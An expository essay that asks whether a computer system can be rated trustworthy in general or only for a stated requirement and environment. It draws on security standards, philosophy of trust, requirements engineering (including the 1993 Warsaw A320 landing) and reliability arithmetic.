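# Can a computer system be judged trustworthy in general, or only for a stated use?

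## The question and the terms it turns on

A computer system is trustworthy if it deserves the reliance people place on it. Engineers, buyers and regulators disagree about how to judge this. One view is that nobody can call a system trustworthy without saying what it has to do, for whom and in what surroundings. The other is that experts can examine a product once and give it a grade that any buyer can use. The designers of official security ratings put this second view into practice. The dispute developed around operating systems for military computers and now extends to AI models, which one company trains and many others build into their own products.

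Suppose two machines run the same version of an operating system with the same settings. One sits in a locked office with no network connection, and an accountant uses it to prepare the payroll. The other is a web server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet. Suppose also that the networking code has a flaw that lets a stranger take over the machine by sending it a malformed message. The server may be taken over within days, but nobody can send such a message to the office machine, which may go on printing correct payslips for years.

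Software good enough for the server may not be good enough for the office, even if the server seems the harder test. Suppose the login screen has a flaw too, and anyone at the keyboard can get past it by holding down two keys. The flaw does no harm on the server, which stands in a guarded data centre with no keyboard attached. In the office, it would let a cleaner see everyone's salary. What counts as failure also differs. The accountant switches the office machine off every evening, but the server has failed if it stops responding for an hour. Even someone who has read every line of the code and knows about both flaws has no obvious single answer to whether the software is trustworthy.

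A *requirement* is a stated expectation of what the system must do or never do, such as paying the right people or never revealing a salary. The *environment* is everything outside the system that affects whether it meets the requirement, including people and connected machines. An *assumption* is a condition on the environment that a claim depends on but the system does not ensure, such as that nobody will plug in a network cable. *Context* is the broader term for the requirement, environment, users and adversaries against which someone judges a claim.

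"System" also has more than one meaning. A manufacturer usually means the product it sells, while a business may also include its applications, staff and customers. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats a system's properties as arising partly from its interactions with its environment. Some of the disagreement about trust arises because people include different things in the system they are judging.

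### Trusted and trustworthy

A system or component is *trusted* when somebody relies on it, so that its failure would break the requirement, whether or not it deserves that reliance. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, describes a trusted component as one that enforces the security rules on other components, so that the security of the whole depends on its working flawlessly. A component can fit this description and still have flaws. On both machines in the example, the operating system is trusted from the day of installation, despite its flaws.

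*Trustworthy* means deserving of that reliance, on the evidence. In *Reflections on System Trustworthiness*, the computer scientist Peter Neumann (2007) complained that users often trust systems that are not worthy of it. His 2004 report, quoted in *Trustworthiness and Assurance* (McEvilley and Winstead, 2023), lists some of the reasons: people may have no alternative, they may be naive, or they may not realise that trustworthiness is necessary. The accountant probably has no alternative, since the operating system came with the computer.

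The words "on the evidence" matter because engineers tend to use "trustworthy" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech, where an honest stranger is trustworthy before anyone has checked. For Shirey, a trustworthy system warrants trust because someone can validate its behaviour convincingly, for example through formal analysis or code review. NIST likewise reserves the word for cases where sufficient evidence supports the claim. A flawless program that nobody has examined is not yet trustworthy in this sense.

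### From confidence to official approval

*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system meets its requirement, and also the work of producing that confidence. McEvilley and Winstead, engineers at the MITRE Corporation, note that this work can end with good grounds to believe the claim that the system meets its requirement, good grounds to reject it, or too little evidence for any conclusion. A search that finds no flaws in an operating system may still leave the claim undecided. According to NIST, people can observe that something is insecure, but no observation justifies declaring an arbitrary system secure.

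Three kinds of official judgement draw on assurance. In a *product evaluation*, assessors check a product against fixed criteria, regardless of where anyone will use it. A *certification* is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or product meets given criteria, though the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's old standard for rating operating systems, uses the word more narrowly. *Accreditation* is an official's decision to let a particular system operate in a particular place and to accept the remaining risk. Even if a laboratory evaluated the operating system in the example and an agency certified the result, an official would still have to decide whether to connect the server.

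Government terminology has long covered both kinds of judgement. The *Glossary of Computer Security Terms* includes abbreviations for Evaluated Products List and for Designated Approving Authority, the official who accredits an installation. General ratings therefore never removed the need for a local decision. The dispute is over how much that official can learn from an evaluation made beforehand, without a particular installation in mind.

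### Definitions with expectations built in

Neumann defines trustworthiness as being "worthy of being trusted to satisfy its expected requirements". The ISO/IEC vocabulary standard *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", where a stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system. Under either definition, a change in what people expect of a system can change whether it is trustworthy, even if the system itself stays the same.

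An engineer can write down requirements and freeze them, but expectations belong to people, who may disagree. For example, an accountant wants quick access to the payroll file, while the staff want hardly anyone to have access to it. ISO/IEC also includes verification in its definition, so an ability nobody can check doesn't count. Neumann makes this point separately, writing that estimates of trustworthiness depend on a logical basis for confidence that the system will predictably satisfy its critical requirements. Schneider (2007), in a draft chapter on computer security, combines these ideas into one test. The system should do everything users expect and nothing else, and there should be a compelling basis for believing that it will.

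Neither Neumann's sentence nor the main ISO/IEC definition mentions the environment. A note to the ISO/IEC definition adds that the characteristics that apply and need verification depend on the context or sector and on the product. Only some of the standard's definitions of those characteristics specify conditions. Reliability is a system's ability to perform as required for a given time "under given conditions", which include stress levels and maintenance. Safety holds under defined conditions, and usability is relative to specified users, goals and context of use. Security, however, is defined without conditions, as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to cause harm or damage. The definition of robustness adapts an existing one about maintaining performance under "any" circumstances, replacing "any" with "a variety of".

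People in the trade also use "trusted system" for a kind of machine. Shirey traces this usage to the handling of military secrets and defines a trusted system as one with enough hardware and software assurance measures to allow it to process a range of sensitive or classified information at the same time. In this sense, people can call an unplugged computer a trusted system, much as they might call a parked vehicle an ambulance. But the definition still specifies a use, handling sensitive information, so the label gives no reason to think the machine would be a good choice for another use, such as controlling a drug pump.

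Shirey's other sense of the term is broader and more demanding. It covers a system that does what design and policy require, and nothing else, despite environmental disruption, human error and hostile attack. In this sense, the environment is a source of trouble that the system must withstand, with no limit on how much. *What Is a Trusted System?*, from the textbook *Security in Computing*, gives "secure" an unconditional meaning, under which a secure system should "withstand all attacks, today, tomorrow, and a century from now". Security in this sense has no degrees and does not depend on a stated use. The same passage contrasts security with quality, where a buyer cares more about an objective appraisal than the seller's claim.

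### Three claims inside "context-dependent"

NIST calls the idea of an adequately secure system "inherently context-dependent". People who use that phrase may be making a claim about meaning, truth or evidence, and they often switch between them without saying so.

The claim about meaning is that a statement of trust is incomplete without a requirement and an environment. On this view, "the operating system is trustworthy" is incomplete, like "this key fits" without a named lock. The definitions by Neumann and ISO/IEC support the need for a requirement. They give less support to the need for an environment, since a person could in principle expect a system to work everywhere. No test result bears directly on the claim about meaning, because it concerns what a speaker must specify to say something definite.

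The claim about truth is that a system can meet a requirement in one environment and fail it in another. One real example is enough to establish this. Neumann's column in Communications of the ACM, *Trustworthiness and Truthfulness Are Essential*, describes a possible example, a vehicle system that judges how slippery the road is by whether the windscreen wipers are on. This method may work tolerably in rain, but on a clear night with ice on the road, the wipers are off and the system gives the wrong answer even though nothing is broken. One example can't show how often a change of environment turns success into failure, or how many products would work in a new environment without trouble.

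The claim about evidence is that results gathered in one setting may not support a conclusion about another. Five years without an incident on the isolated office machine are almost no evidence about the networking code, because nothing has exercised it in that time. This can be so even when the system is equally trustworthy in both settings. If the networking code were perfect, the operating system would resist malformed messages on the server too, but the five years in the office would still be no reason to believe it.

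Evidence from one setting can also apply to another where the outcome differs, if the evaluator knows which differences matter. An engineer who has found the networking flaw by reading the code, and who knows which machine has a cable, can predict both outcomes without visiting either site. Such knowledge can go out of date, because a system's setting can change even if nobody moves the system. According to the Communications of the ACM column, evaluators typically assess a system only against the threats they perceive, and their initial assumptions may be wrong or may change as new kinds of threat appear.

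A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. The designer of a rating scheme might accept the claim about truth but deny the claim about meaning, arguing that the operating system has a certain grade and that it succeeds in the office but fails on the server because the server needs a higher one. The two flaws in the example are a problem for this argument if there is only one scale, because the login flaw matters in the office and the networking flaw matters on the server. The argument is somewhat stronger if separate properties get separate grades. Someone on the opposite side might accept the claim about meaning and find it easy to satisfy by adding "for ordinary office use" after "trustworthy" and changing nothing else.

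### The case for general ratings

*Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (Fettweis, Grünberg and colleagues, 2024) observes that hardly anyone has the expertise or tools to assess a computer system, and that even experts often lack the detailed information a full evaluation needs. People therefore delegate the judgement to organisations that label products, and Fettweis and colleagues expect this to continue. A label is most useful when it allows comparison. Someone choosing among three operating systems gets little help from three reports that each describe a different company's network, staff and adversaries. ISO/IEC give the need to communicate the trustworthiness of products as a reason for their standard, although they define trustworthiness by stakeholders' expectations. NIST has also proposed a preliminary framework for software whose ultimate goal is to calculate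 a trustworthiness factor.

A company that writes an operating system ships it before it knows who the buyers are, and buyers later change what they use it for. If every assessment had to wait for a stated use, each buyer would have to pay for much of the same code review, encryption checks and tests against known attacks. Much of that work would give the same results for every buyer, so it makes sense to do it once and publish the results.

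Some flaws also matter in every setting. A routine that occasionally corrupts files while saving them is a defect for anyone who keeps files, and a secret master password in every copy of a system is hard to excuse anywhere. A critic can object that "every setting" is still a list of environments, though a very long one. The evaluator can reply that buyers mean a list that long when they say "in general".

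A rating may also have something stable to measure. Fettweis and colleagues give the example of DES, an encryption method from the 1970s. Finding a secret DES key takes about as much calculation now as it did then, but the same money buys far more computing power, so an attack that once took years now takes minutes. They suggest giving a system two values, an "absolute" one that stays fixed and allows comparison, and a "relative" one that changes with current conditions. They also acknowledge that the level of trustworthiness always depends on what a given user expects, and that no universal measure of it exists yet.

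The form of such a measure is also open. A single number is easier to compare than a list with one value for each property, but it hides much of what the list shows. Fettweis and colleagues point to consumer reports, which often print both, and to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of software flaws. It gives each flaw a single score for quick use and lets administrators adjust that score for their own situation, for example where a firewall makes the flaw harder to exploit. The networking flaw in the example would have the same published score for every owner of the operating system, but the accountant, whose computer has no network cable, could lower it almost to zero.

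## Arguments from the meaning of trust

"The operating system is trustworthy" may be an incomplete statement, like "this key fits", which leaves out the lock. If so, more testing of the system won't complete it. Philosophers have argued for decades about what a statement of trust has to specify. They were mostly thinking of people, such as friends and babysitters, but some security engineers have reached similar positions while working on computers.

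### Trusting someone to do something

One approach to the dispute is to ask how many things trust relates. "Ann trusts Ben to feed the cat" relates the person who trusts, the person she trusts and the task, so philosophers call trust of this form three-place. Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* described trust as letting another person look after something one cares about, which makes that thing the third element. Russell Hardin held that one person trusts another in certain matters because she thinks his interests include her own. On this view, Ann might trust Ben with her savings but not with her children.

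"Ann trusts Ben" mentions two people but no task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton argued in *Trust as a Two-Place Relation* (2017) that this shorter form is the basic one and that trust in particular matters derives from it. Paul Faulkner has defended a similar view. Much of ordinary life fits it. People rarely keep a list of the tasks for which they trust an old friend, and they ask for a new kind of favour without assessing the friend again. Ann wouldn't let Ben take out her appendix, but it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't trust him.

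If trust involves a person who trusts, someone or something trusted, and a task, then trustworthiness presumably involves all three as well. "Ben is trustworthy" is then short for something like "Ben deserves Ann's trust with the cat", and listeners have to infer the missing parts. The two-place view drops the task, so it seems more compatible with general ratings of computer systems. However, it still specifies who does the trusting, and a rating has to hold for buyers whom the assessors have never met. Ann can also leave the tasks open because she knows Ben well enough to guess how he would behave in a situation neither of them foresaw, whereas the accountant with the payroll machine doesn't know the operating system in that way.

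### Being trustworthy to everybody

Most theorists treat trustworthiness as relative to particular people, particular matters or both. On this view, each added group or use makes trustworthiness harder to achieve. Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022), in *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, discuss this problem in national identification systems, which states run so that people can prove who they are. Such a system is about the worst case because it has to serve a whole population with conflicting interests.

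Smart and colleagues imagine a terrorist who trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd, to show why theorists tie trustworthiness to particular people. If the car does it, it seems trustworthy to the terrorist and untrustworthy to the pedestrians. If it takes him to a police station instead, it seems untrustworthy to him and trustworthy to them. They use the example of a dentist who is good with teeth but can't keep a secret to show why theorists also tie trustworthiness to particular matters.

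Smart and colleagues think that something can be trustworthy without qualification, and they argue for this by comparing trust with promises. People who are good at promising keep their promises and avoid making ones they can't keep. Someone who promises to repay a loan with no prospect of having the money has promised badly, even if she then wins the lottery and pays. Similarly, they argue, a trustworthy agent either does what people trust it to do or makes clear beforehand that it won't. Another writer, Robbins, would trust his wife to edit a paper but not to fly a plane. Smart and colleagues reply that she would refuse if he asked her to fly one, and that her refusal is a sign of trustworthiness. On their account, an agent is trustworthy without qualification if it tries to minimise mistaken expectations among everyone who might trust it, and gives all such mistakes equal weight.

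This account works better for a wife than for an operating system. A manufacturer can print "do not connect to the internet" on the box, and some software refuses to run in conditions its makers didn't plan for. But manufacturers can only warn about failures they know of or suspect. In the earlier example, if nobody has found the networking flaw, nobody can warn the server's owner, whose expectation is mistaken however candid the manufacturer is. The account also seems too lenient toward products that promise little. A program that rejected every job, with a clear message saying so, would disappoint nobody. Someone choosing an operating system wants to know what it will do, as well as whether the seller is frank about what it won't. And a frank seller's list of limits is mostly a list of uses and surroundings, so the judgment still depends on context. Smart and colleagues claim only that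 there is room for an absolute notion beside the relative ones, not that the relative ones are wrong.

*What Is Trustworthiness?* (2023), by Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion, offers another account of what it means to call someone trustworthy without qualification. It treats trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A person is trustworthy about a particular matter, such as looking after a cat, if they are disposed to fulfil their obligations in that matter. They are trustworthy without qualification if they come close enough to someone who would fulfil all their obligations, and how close they must come depends on the context in which people are speaking.

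Basing the account on obligations resolves some of the awkward cases. A car has no duty to run people over, and Robbins's wife has no duty to fly planes, so neither is less trustworthy for not doing these things. Smart and colleagues ask whether everyone is infinitely untrustworthy, since a person can do only a finite number of things and can't do infinitely many others. If only obligations count, the answer is no, because nobody has a duty to do most of the things they can't do.

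Suppose an assessor applied this to operating systems, replacing obligations with the requirements a manufacturer has accepted. If the assessor announced a threshold, "trustworthy" would have a definite meaning without naming a task. But two operating systems could each meet nineteen of their twenty requirements, one having the networking flaw from the earlier example and the other the login flaw. A simple count would give them the same grade, though the accountant should buy only the first. Kelp and Simion explain how someone can be trustworthy overall, given how he does on particular matters. The accountant needs to infer from the overall grade how a system does on one particular matter, and an imperfect score doesn't support that inference.

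### Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

Baier distinguished trust from reliance. Someone who relies on a shelf is annoyed when it falls, but she doesn't feel betrayed, as she might if a friend let her down. Baier thought the difference lay in the friend's goodwill, which payroll software doesn't have. Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes considered what this means for technology in *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?* (2010). Some theorists treat trust as a reasonable bet on how something will behave, and for them, calling a machine trustworthy hardly differs from calling it reliable. Others require the trusted party to have the right kind of motive. The paper concluded that this richer notion doesn't carry over straightforwardly to technology, even to intelligent systems that interact with their users.

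Who is right about this matters less to the dispute about ratings than one might expect. An engineer who says "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" would still need to state a context, and that need would be easier to see because the definition of the word in the ISO/IEC vocabulary includes "under given conditions".

Simion and Kelp defend calling AI systems trustworthy by deriving obligations from functions. A drug pump's function is to deliver a certain dose, so in a sense it ought to deliver that dose, much as a heart ought to pump blood, even if the pump has no motives. They also object to defining trustworthy AI by a checklist of features, such as safety and fairness. As Smart and colleagues report the objection, such a list doesn't explain what the features have to do with trustworthiness. A system's function could explain the connection, since a drug pump needs accuracy to deliver the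 right dose. But this approach works best when the function is narrow. It is hard to say what a general-purpose operating system is for without listing what people do with it, and the same is true of an AI model that other companies build into their own products.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Alon Jacovi and colleagues define trust in an AI model as the belief that it will keep to a specific contract, meaning a stated expectation about its behaviour. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. One model might keep a contract about the accuracy of its answers but break another about treating groups of people equally. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only when it results from the model's trustworthiness. If a user trusts a model because its interface is pleasant, that trust is unwarranted even if the model is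 trustworthy. A rating could give the user a better reason for trust, as long as the user knows which contract the assessors checked.

### Different people relying on different things

*Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states that "a trusted system must be trusted for something". For example, people might trust a system to control a shuttle launch, or to find all the 1988 court opinions on civil rights. Security specialists tried to take over the word "trusted" for their own concerns. They had some success because security was the field where people had worked hardest to specify and build trustworthy systems.

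In *A New Paradigm for Trusted Systems* (1993), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning argued that trust is an assessment that users make, not a property that engineers can design into a system. Harbison developed a related idea in detail in his Cambridge doctoral dissertation, *Trusting in Computer Systems* (1997). He objected that the Orange Book assumed a single viewpoint and a single boundary, with the trusted parts inside. The Orange Book also made security depend on administrators entering the right settings, but did not count the administrators as part of the system.

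Harbison illustrates a difference in viewpoint with a cash machine. The customer wants the cash she asks for and doesn't want to pay for other people's withdrawals. The bank wants to avoid fraud and avoid giving cash to the wrong person. A machine that sometimes charged a customer for money she never received could still do everything the bank wants. He mentions customers who found withdrawals on their accounts that they hadn't made, and learned at their own expense that a bank's confidence in its machines is a poor measure of the customer's risk.

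Third parties complicate trust. Suppose two people who have never met want to exchange encrypted messages. The sender needs the recipient's public key, the part of an encryption key pair that its owner can safely give away, and gets it from a company that keeps a directory. She relies on the company to supply the right key, because if she used an impostor's key, the impostor could read her message. The recipient relies on the company not to list a false key under his name, although he may never have dealt with the company. According to Harbison, different parties trust such "trusted third parties" for many different things, and some users don't know what they are trusting them for.

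The company that keeps the key directory may also deliver the messages. It could then give the sender its own key in place of the recipient's, read the message, encrypt it again with the recipient's real key and pass it on, perhaps without either of them noticing. A company that kept only the directory would find this harder, because it would first have to intercept the messages. So users have to trust the directory more when its owner also delivers the messages, even if the directory is run in the same way. Harbison warned that a third party's other roles may be incompatible with the trust people place in it. He would also count the communications network as a third party, though most users never think about it.

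Even people with the same simple goal can want incompatible things when something goes wrong. Harbison describes a server that holds one message for a traveller called ALF. In friendly surroundings, delivery needs only three things: ALF can see that a message has arrived, the server accepts his identity, and it gives him the message. For hostile surroundings, Harbison adds four more conditions, including that ALF can tell a genuine message from a counterfeit and an empty server from one that somebody has robbed. He also proposes rules under which the server destroys itself and the message if anyone tampers with it. These rules put secrecy ahead of delivery, which would suit a sender with a dangerous secret but would be disastrous if the message were a warning to ALF to leave town.

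Harbison calls trust a substitute for knowledge. People fall back on it when they need a fact to go on with and don't have it. The definition of trust by Faigin, Clifford and colleagues (2000), in *Defining, Computing, and Interpreting Trust*, as "an axiomatic acceptance of some quality or statement", is close to this, since an axiom is something one accepts without proof. Harbison's illustration is a finance officer whose honesty his boss has never doubted. The officer drinks, however, and figures that leave his department after a long lunch tend to need correcting. Harbison separates the two attitudes with a small piece of logic, in which A and B are people and S is a statement:

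- A *trusts* B about S if, when B says S, A believes that B believes S.
- A *believes* B about S if, when B says S, A believes S.

A boss can trust an officer about the accounts but not believe him. Asking only whether the boss trusts the officer would miss the difference between honesty and competence.

Harbison also denies that trust passes along a chain, although reliance does. The accountant relies on the company that wrote the operating system. If that company relies on a supplier for some component, the accountant relies on the supplier too, without having heard of it. But it would be strange to say the accountant trusts the supplier.

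These arguments are persuasive about trust, but a rating is meant to describe trustworthiness, and Harbison distinguishes the two. His slogan is "trust is something I do; trustworthy is something it is". He even says that most uses of "trust" in computing are really statements about trustworthiness. The designer of a rating scheme could accept all his examples, concede that the products should not have been called "trusted", and keep issuing the same grades. Denning's argument has the same limitation. Users may well make the assessment, but a fact about the system can still make it right or wrong. Harbison also doubts general ratings because people often apply a design made for one context inappropriately in another, but that reason comes from his experience of computer systems, not from the meaning of "trust".

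Bradbury, Prince and colleagues (2022), in *Attributes and Dimensions of Trust in Secure Systems*, close the gap between trust and trustworthiness by treating both as judgements. They argue that two assessors with exactly the same evidence can disagree because each has a different threshold. But they define "trustworthiness" oddly, as a measure of how uncertain an assessor is about what a system will do. Something that people confidently expect to misbehave can therefore count as trustworthy, which hardly any buyer means by the word.

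A more useful part of Bradbury and colleagues' paper doesn't depend on the definition. They examine a system in which small devices pass computing tasks to a more powerful machine nearby. The devices rate that machine by whether it ignores a task, responds late or returns a wrong answer. Nobody gathers evidence about which software the machine is running, or whether it also does things it shouldn't. They conclude that nobody should call such a system trustworthy as a whole. That seems right, but their objection is that evidence is missing, and an evaluator could try to collect it.

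### Doing without the word

Some security researchers would rather drop the word "trust". In *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, Gollmann (2006) describes how it acquired several meanings. In the 1980s, security engineers still kept "trusted" and "trustworthy" apart. Later, programmers began to call code "trusted" when it ran with many privileges. This sounds like praise, but it means that a flaw in the code could do a lot of damage. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defined "roots of trust" as components that must behave as expected because nobody can detect their misbehavior. Its definition then moved on to the trustworthiness of the whole platform, which Gollmann complains destroyed the careful distinction between "trusted" and "trustworthy". He regards "trust" as a placeholder that researchers should replace with more precise terms once they understand a problem.

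Singer and Bishop (2020) argue in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful* that vulnerabilities come from trust. In their definition, Anna trusts Bill if she relies on him and can't, or chooses not to, monitor or control whether he meets her expectations. One example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software. One computer could send another a short text, with a number giving its length, and ask for the text back. The receiving computer didn't check the number, so an attacker who gave too high a number also got back whatever lay next to the text in memory, which could include private encryption keys.

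Singer and Bishop want organisations to list everything they rely on, add checks where they can, and accept the remaining risk knowingly. They admit that a check often just moves the reliance somewhere else. For example, network addresses are easy to forge, so engineers turned to cryptographic keys, and now everyone relies on the people who manage the keys.

Much of such a list depends on the particular installation, because the buyer's settings and business partners create many of the relationships, but some of it is the same for everyone. Singer and Bishop describe an attack by the programmer Ken Thompson on a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into something a machine can run. His altered compiler added a secret password to the login program and added the alteration to any new copy of the compiler. An evaluator who read all the source code of both programs would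 have found nothing wrong. Every user of that compiler had the same problem, whatever they used their computers for. So even if everyone stopped talking about trust, they would still have to ask which of these reliances an evaluator can examine once for all buyers and which can be examined only at a particular site.

### Relative and still objective

Nail varnish dissolves in acetone but not in water, so the question "Is it soluble?" has no answer until someone names a liquid. Once they do, the answer is a matter of fact. A chemist can measure the varnish's solubility in that liquid and publish the result for others to use without repeating the measurement. The varnish is soluble in acetone even when there is no acetone nearby.

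Smart and colleagues start from the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition, a property that something can have even when events keep it from showing. A courier may be disposed to deliver a parcel by eight in the evening and still fail because of something outside his control. If a system's trustworthiness is a disposition, it can be relative to a task and still belong to the system, and a laboratory can assess it before anyone buys the product. Even the terrorist and the pedestrians can agree on what the driverless car would do if someone ordered it into a crowd, and disagree only about whether they want it to do that.

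The designer of a rating scheme can accept that "trustworthy" is incomplete on its own, and can state on the certificate which requirements the product meets and in which environments. This is a good reply to the argument that nobody can rate a product in advance because trust is relative. The arguments about meaning do at least establish that buyers can fairly insist on such a statement, since a grade with no stated requirement leaves them guessing what the assessors looked for.

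The more environments such a certificate could truthfully list, the more general it would be. Chemists can keep their tables fairly short because only a few conditions, chiefly the liquid and the temperature, make much difference, and chemists know which ones. For an operating system, the conditions include its settings, the other programs on the machine, the people who use it and the people who attack it. Attackers can also read the certificate and try something it doesn't cover.

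Some systems may still behave well almost everywhere. Calling such a system trustworthy without qualification would be incomplete but mostly harmless, much as a jeweller who says that gold doesn't dissolve will mislead hardly any customers by leaving out the few exceptions. The same description could be dangerous for a system that behaves well only in some settings. To find out which kind a system is, people need proofs about how it behaves or records of what happened when somebody moved it to new surroundings, because they can't learn this from the meaning of "trustworthy".

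## What can be proved or calculated

Nobody can prove that an operating system is trustworthy until somebody turns the word into a claim with definite parts. In the 1990s the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out what those parts are. W stands for the facts about the world around the machine. S is the specification, which says what the machine does at its boundary with that world, and R is the requirement. The claim is

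W, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift to explain the relation, writing E instead of W. Passengers want the lift to stop at their floor, but a program can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor in the shaft. It therefore relies on facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that stops the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch too low, which is good enough. If a different motor let the car coast for 12 inches, the same program would leave passengers with a step down of nearly four inches.

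Jackson insists that the requirements (R) must follow from the stated properties of the environment (W) and the specification (S), without any further knowledge of the environment. A proof that relies on an unwritten assumption has a gap. Even a proof without gaps doesn't show that its assumptions are true, and Jackson points out that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

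### Aircraft on a wet runway

An airliner can slow down after landing by reversing the thrust of its engines, but doing this in the air could be disastrous. Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, set out a simplified version of the problem for their students in four lines:

- R: reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
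- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the computer detects pulses from the wheel sensor.
- W, part one: the computer detects pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- W, part two: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if the wheels are turning.

The proof is that if the aircraft is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning, so the computer detects pulses and makes reverse thrust available. The same steps taken backwards prove that reverse thrust is available only then. On a very wet runway, however, the tyres can ride up on a film of water, which pilots call aquaplaning, and the wheels may not turn even though the aircraft is moving fast. If they don't, the computer detects no pulses and withholds reverse thrust, as S requires, when the pilots need it. The software has no bug, but R is false because part two of W is false.

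The example comes from the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993, but the real aircraft worked differently. According to the official accident report, in a transcription published by the University of Bielefeld (1996), reverse thrust depended on weight, not wheel rotation. It became available only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The aircraft landed on its right gear, and the left gear touched the runway nine seconds later, some 750 metres further on. Until then the pilots had neither reverse thrust nor ground spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft slow down. The wheel brakes, which did depend on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

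The false assumption was therefore that an aircraft on the runway has enough weight on both main gears. The aircraft's speed, about 20 knots faster than recommended just before landing, also contributed to the accident. The software met its specification, as O'Reilly's *Safety requirements* also notes, but the specification was wrong for that landing.

Engineers can look for such assumptions in advance. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, considers a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, because a faster engine usually means the driver wants to leave. He supposes that an assumption is false and works backwards to what could make it false. Switching on the air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so the handbrake might come off when the driver wants to stay put. He also separates laws of nature, which always hold, from expectations about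 people, which the machine can't enforce. An organisation may have to write procedures for people to follow before it can rely on those expectations.

When a proof fails, Atlee and colleagues give engineers three options. They can make the specification stricter, perhaps by adding a sensor. They can add an assumption, if they can show that it is true. Or they can agree on a weaker requirement with the customer. Engineers must also check that W and S don't contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof would be formally correct but worthless.

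### What an evaluator can check without visiting the site

Whether a program meets S is a separate question from whether S is enough to achieve R. Easterbrook (2004) says in *What are requirements?* that checking a program against a precise specification is entirely objective and could conceivably be automated, provided the properties of the program and the computer are known. This helps product evaluation, because the result will hold for every buyer with the same kind of computer.

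The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra went further and wanted the specification to act as a "logical firewall" between programmers, who would use mathematics to show that the program met it, and people who would find out whether they liked a machine that behaved that way. Jackson replies in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that this doesn't work for systems that act on the physical world. Two parts of a program may affect each other through a motor or a patient, so the program's designers have to understand both. This seems right about designing such a system, but it is a weaker objection when a laboratory receives a finished program and specification and only has to compare them.

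The specification S may not describe what buyers care about. Easterbrook imagines a security system that opens a door for anyone who enters a valid password. Even if the program is correctly certified as meeting its specification, the system might work well in an office, where people are used to keeping passwords secret, and fail in a care home, where residents share passwords because they can't remember them.

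### How often a program fails

Most large programs fail on some inputs, so buyers often want to know how frequently failures will happen. An *operational profile* lists the frequencies with which different kinds of input occur in actual use. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that belong to class i, and θᵢ the probability that the program fails on an input from that class. The probability that it fails on the next input is

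failure probability = Σ pᵢθᵢ

which means multiplying p by θ for each class and adding up the results. Take a program that fails on one in 100,000 routine inputs and one in 100 unusual ones:

| Routine inputs | Unusual inputs | Calculation | Failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 | about 0.00002 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.5 × 0.01 | about 0.005 |

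The program is some 250 times less reliable at the second site, although nobody has changed a line of it.

A supplier might answer by publishing the values of θ and letting each buyer fill in the values of p. This would resemble the chemists' solubility tables, and it works if the classes are narrow enough. But each θ is an average over all the inputs in its class, and "unusual inputs" might be long names at one site and foreign currencies at another. The supplier could keep dividing the classes until each contained a single input, but the table would then be a complete list of the inputs on which the program fails, and a supplier who had that list would probably fix the program.

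Partial knowledge of a new site's inputs can still limit how much the failure probability could rise. If no class of input becomes more than k times as common there, the failure probability can't rise by more than a factor of k. In the example, unusual inputs become 500 times as common, so the limit is a factor of 500, and the actual increase is a factor of about 250. There is no such limit if the new site produces a kind of input that the old one never had. The limit also doesn't help against attackers, because they choose their inputs deliberately. An attacker who finds one malformed message that takes over a server can send that message every time.

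NIST's attempt to calculate a single trustworthiness factor uses numbers that have no such definite meaning. Boland, Cleraux and Fong (2010), in *Toward a Preliminary Framework for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Software*, had to assume that trustworthiness is "largely determined by operational context". They multiply together the scores for attributes a user considers critical, such as safety, multiply the result by a weighted sum of scores for merely desirable attributes, and divide by the highest possible total. The division cancels out the weights on the critical attributes, so users mainly influence the result by deciding which attributes are critical. The weights express importance, which can't be counted the way the frequency of a kind of input can, and a score of 0.8 doesn't measure how often the software will fail.

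### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program fails with probability p each time it runs. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the true failure probability is below p needs enough tests that a program as bad as p would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of tests, all of which the program must pass:

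n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 0.001 and 99% confidence, a program must pass 4,603 tests without a failure. A program with a failure probability of 0.001 or more would have at most a 1% chance of passing them all. This doesn't mean that a program that passes has a 99% probability of being good enough.

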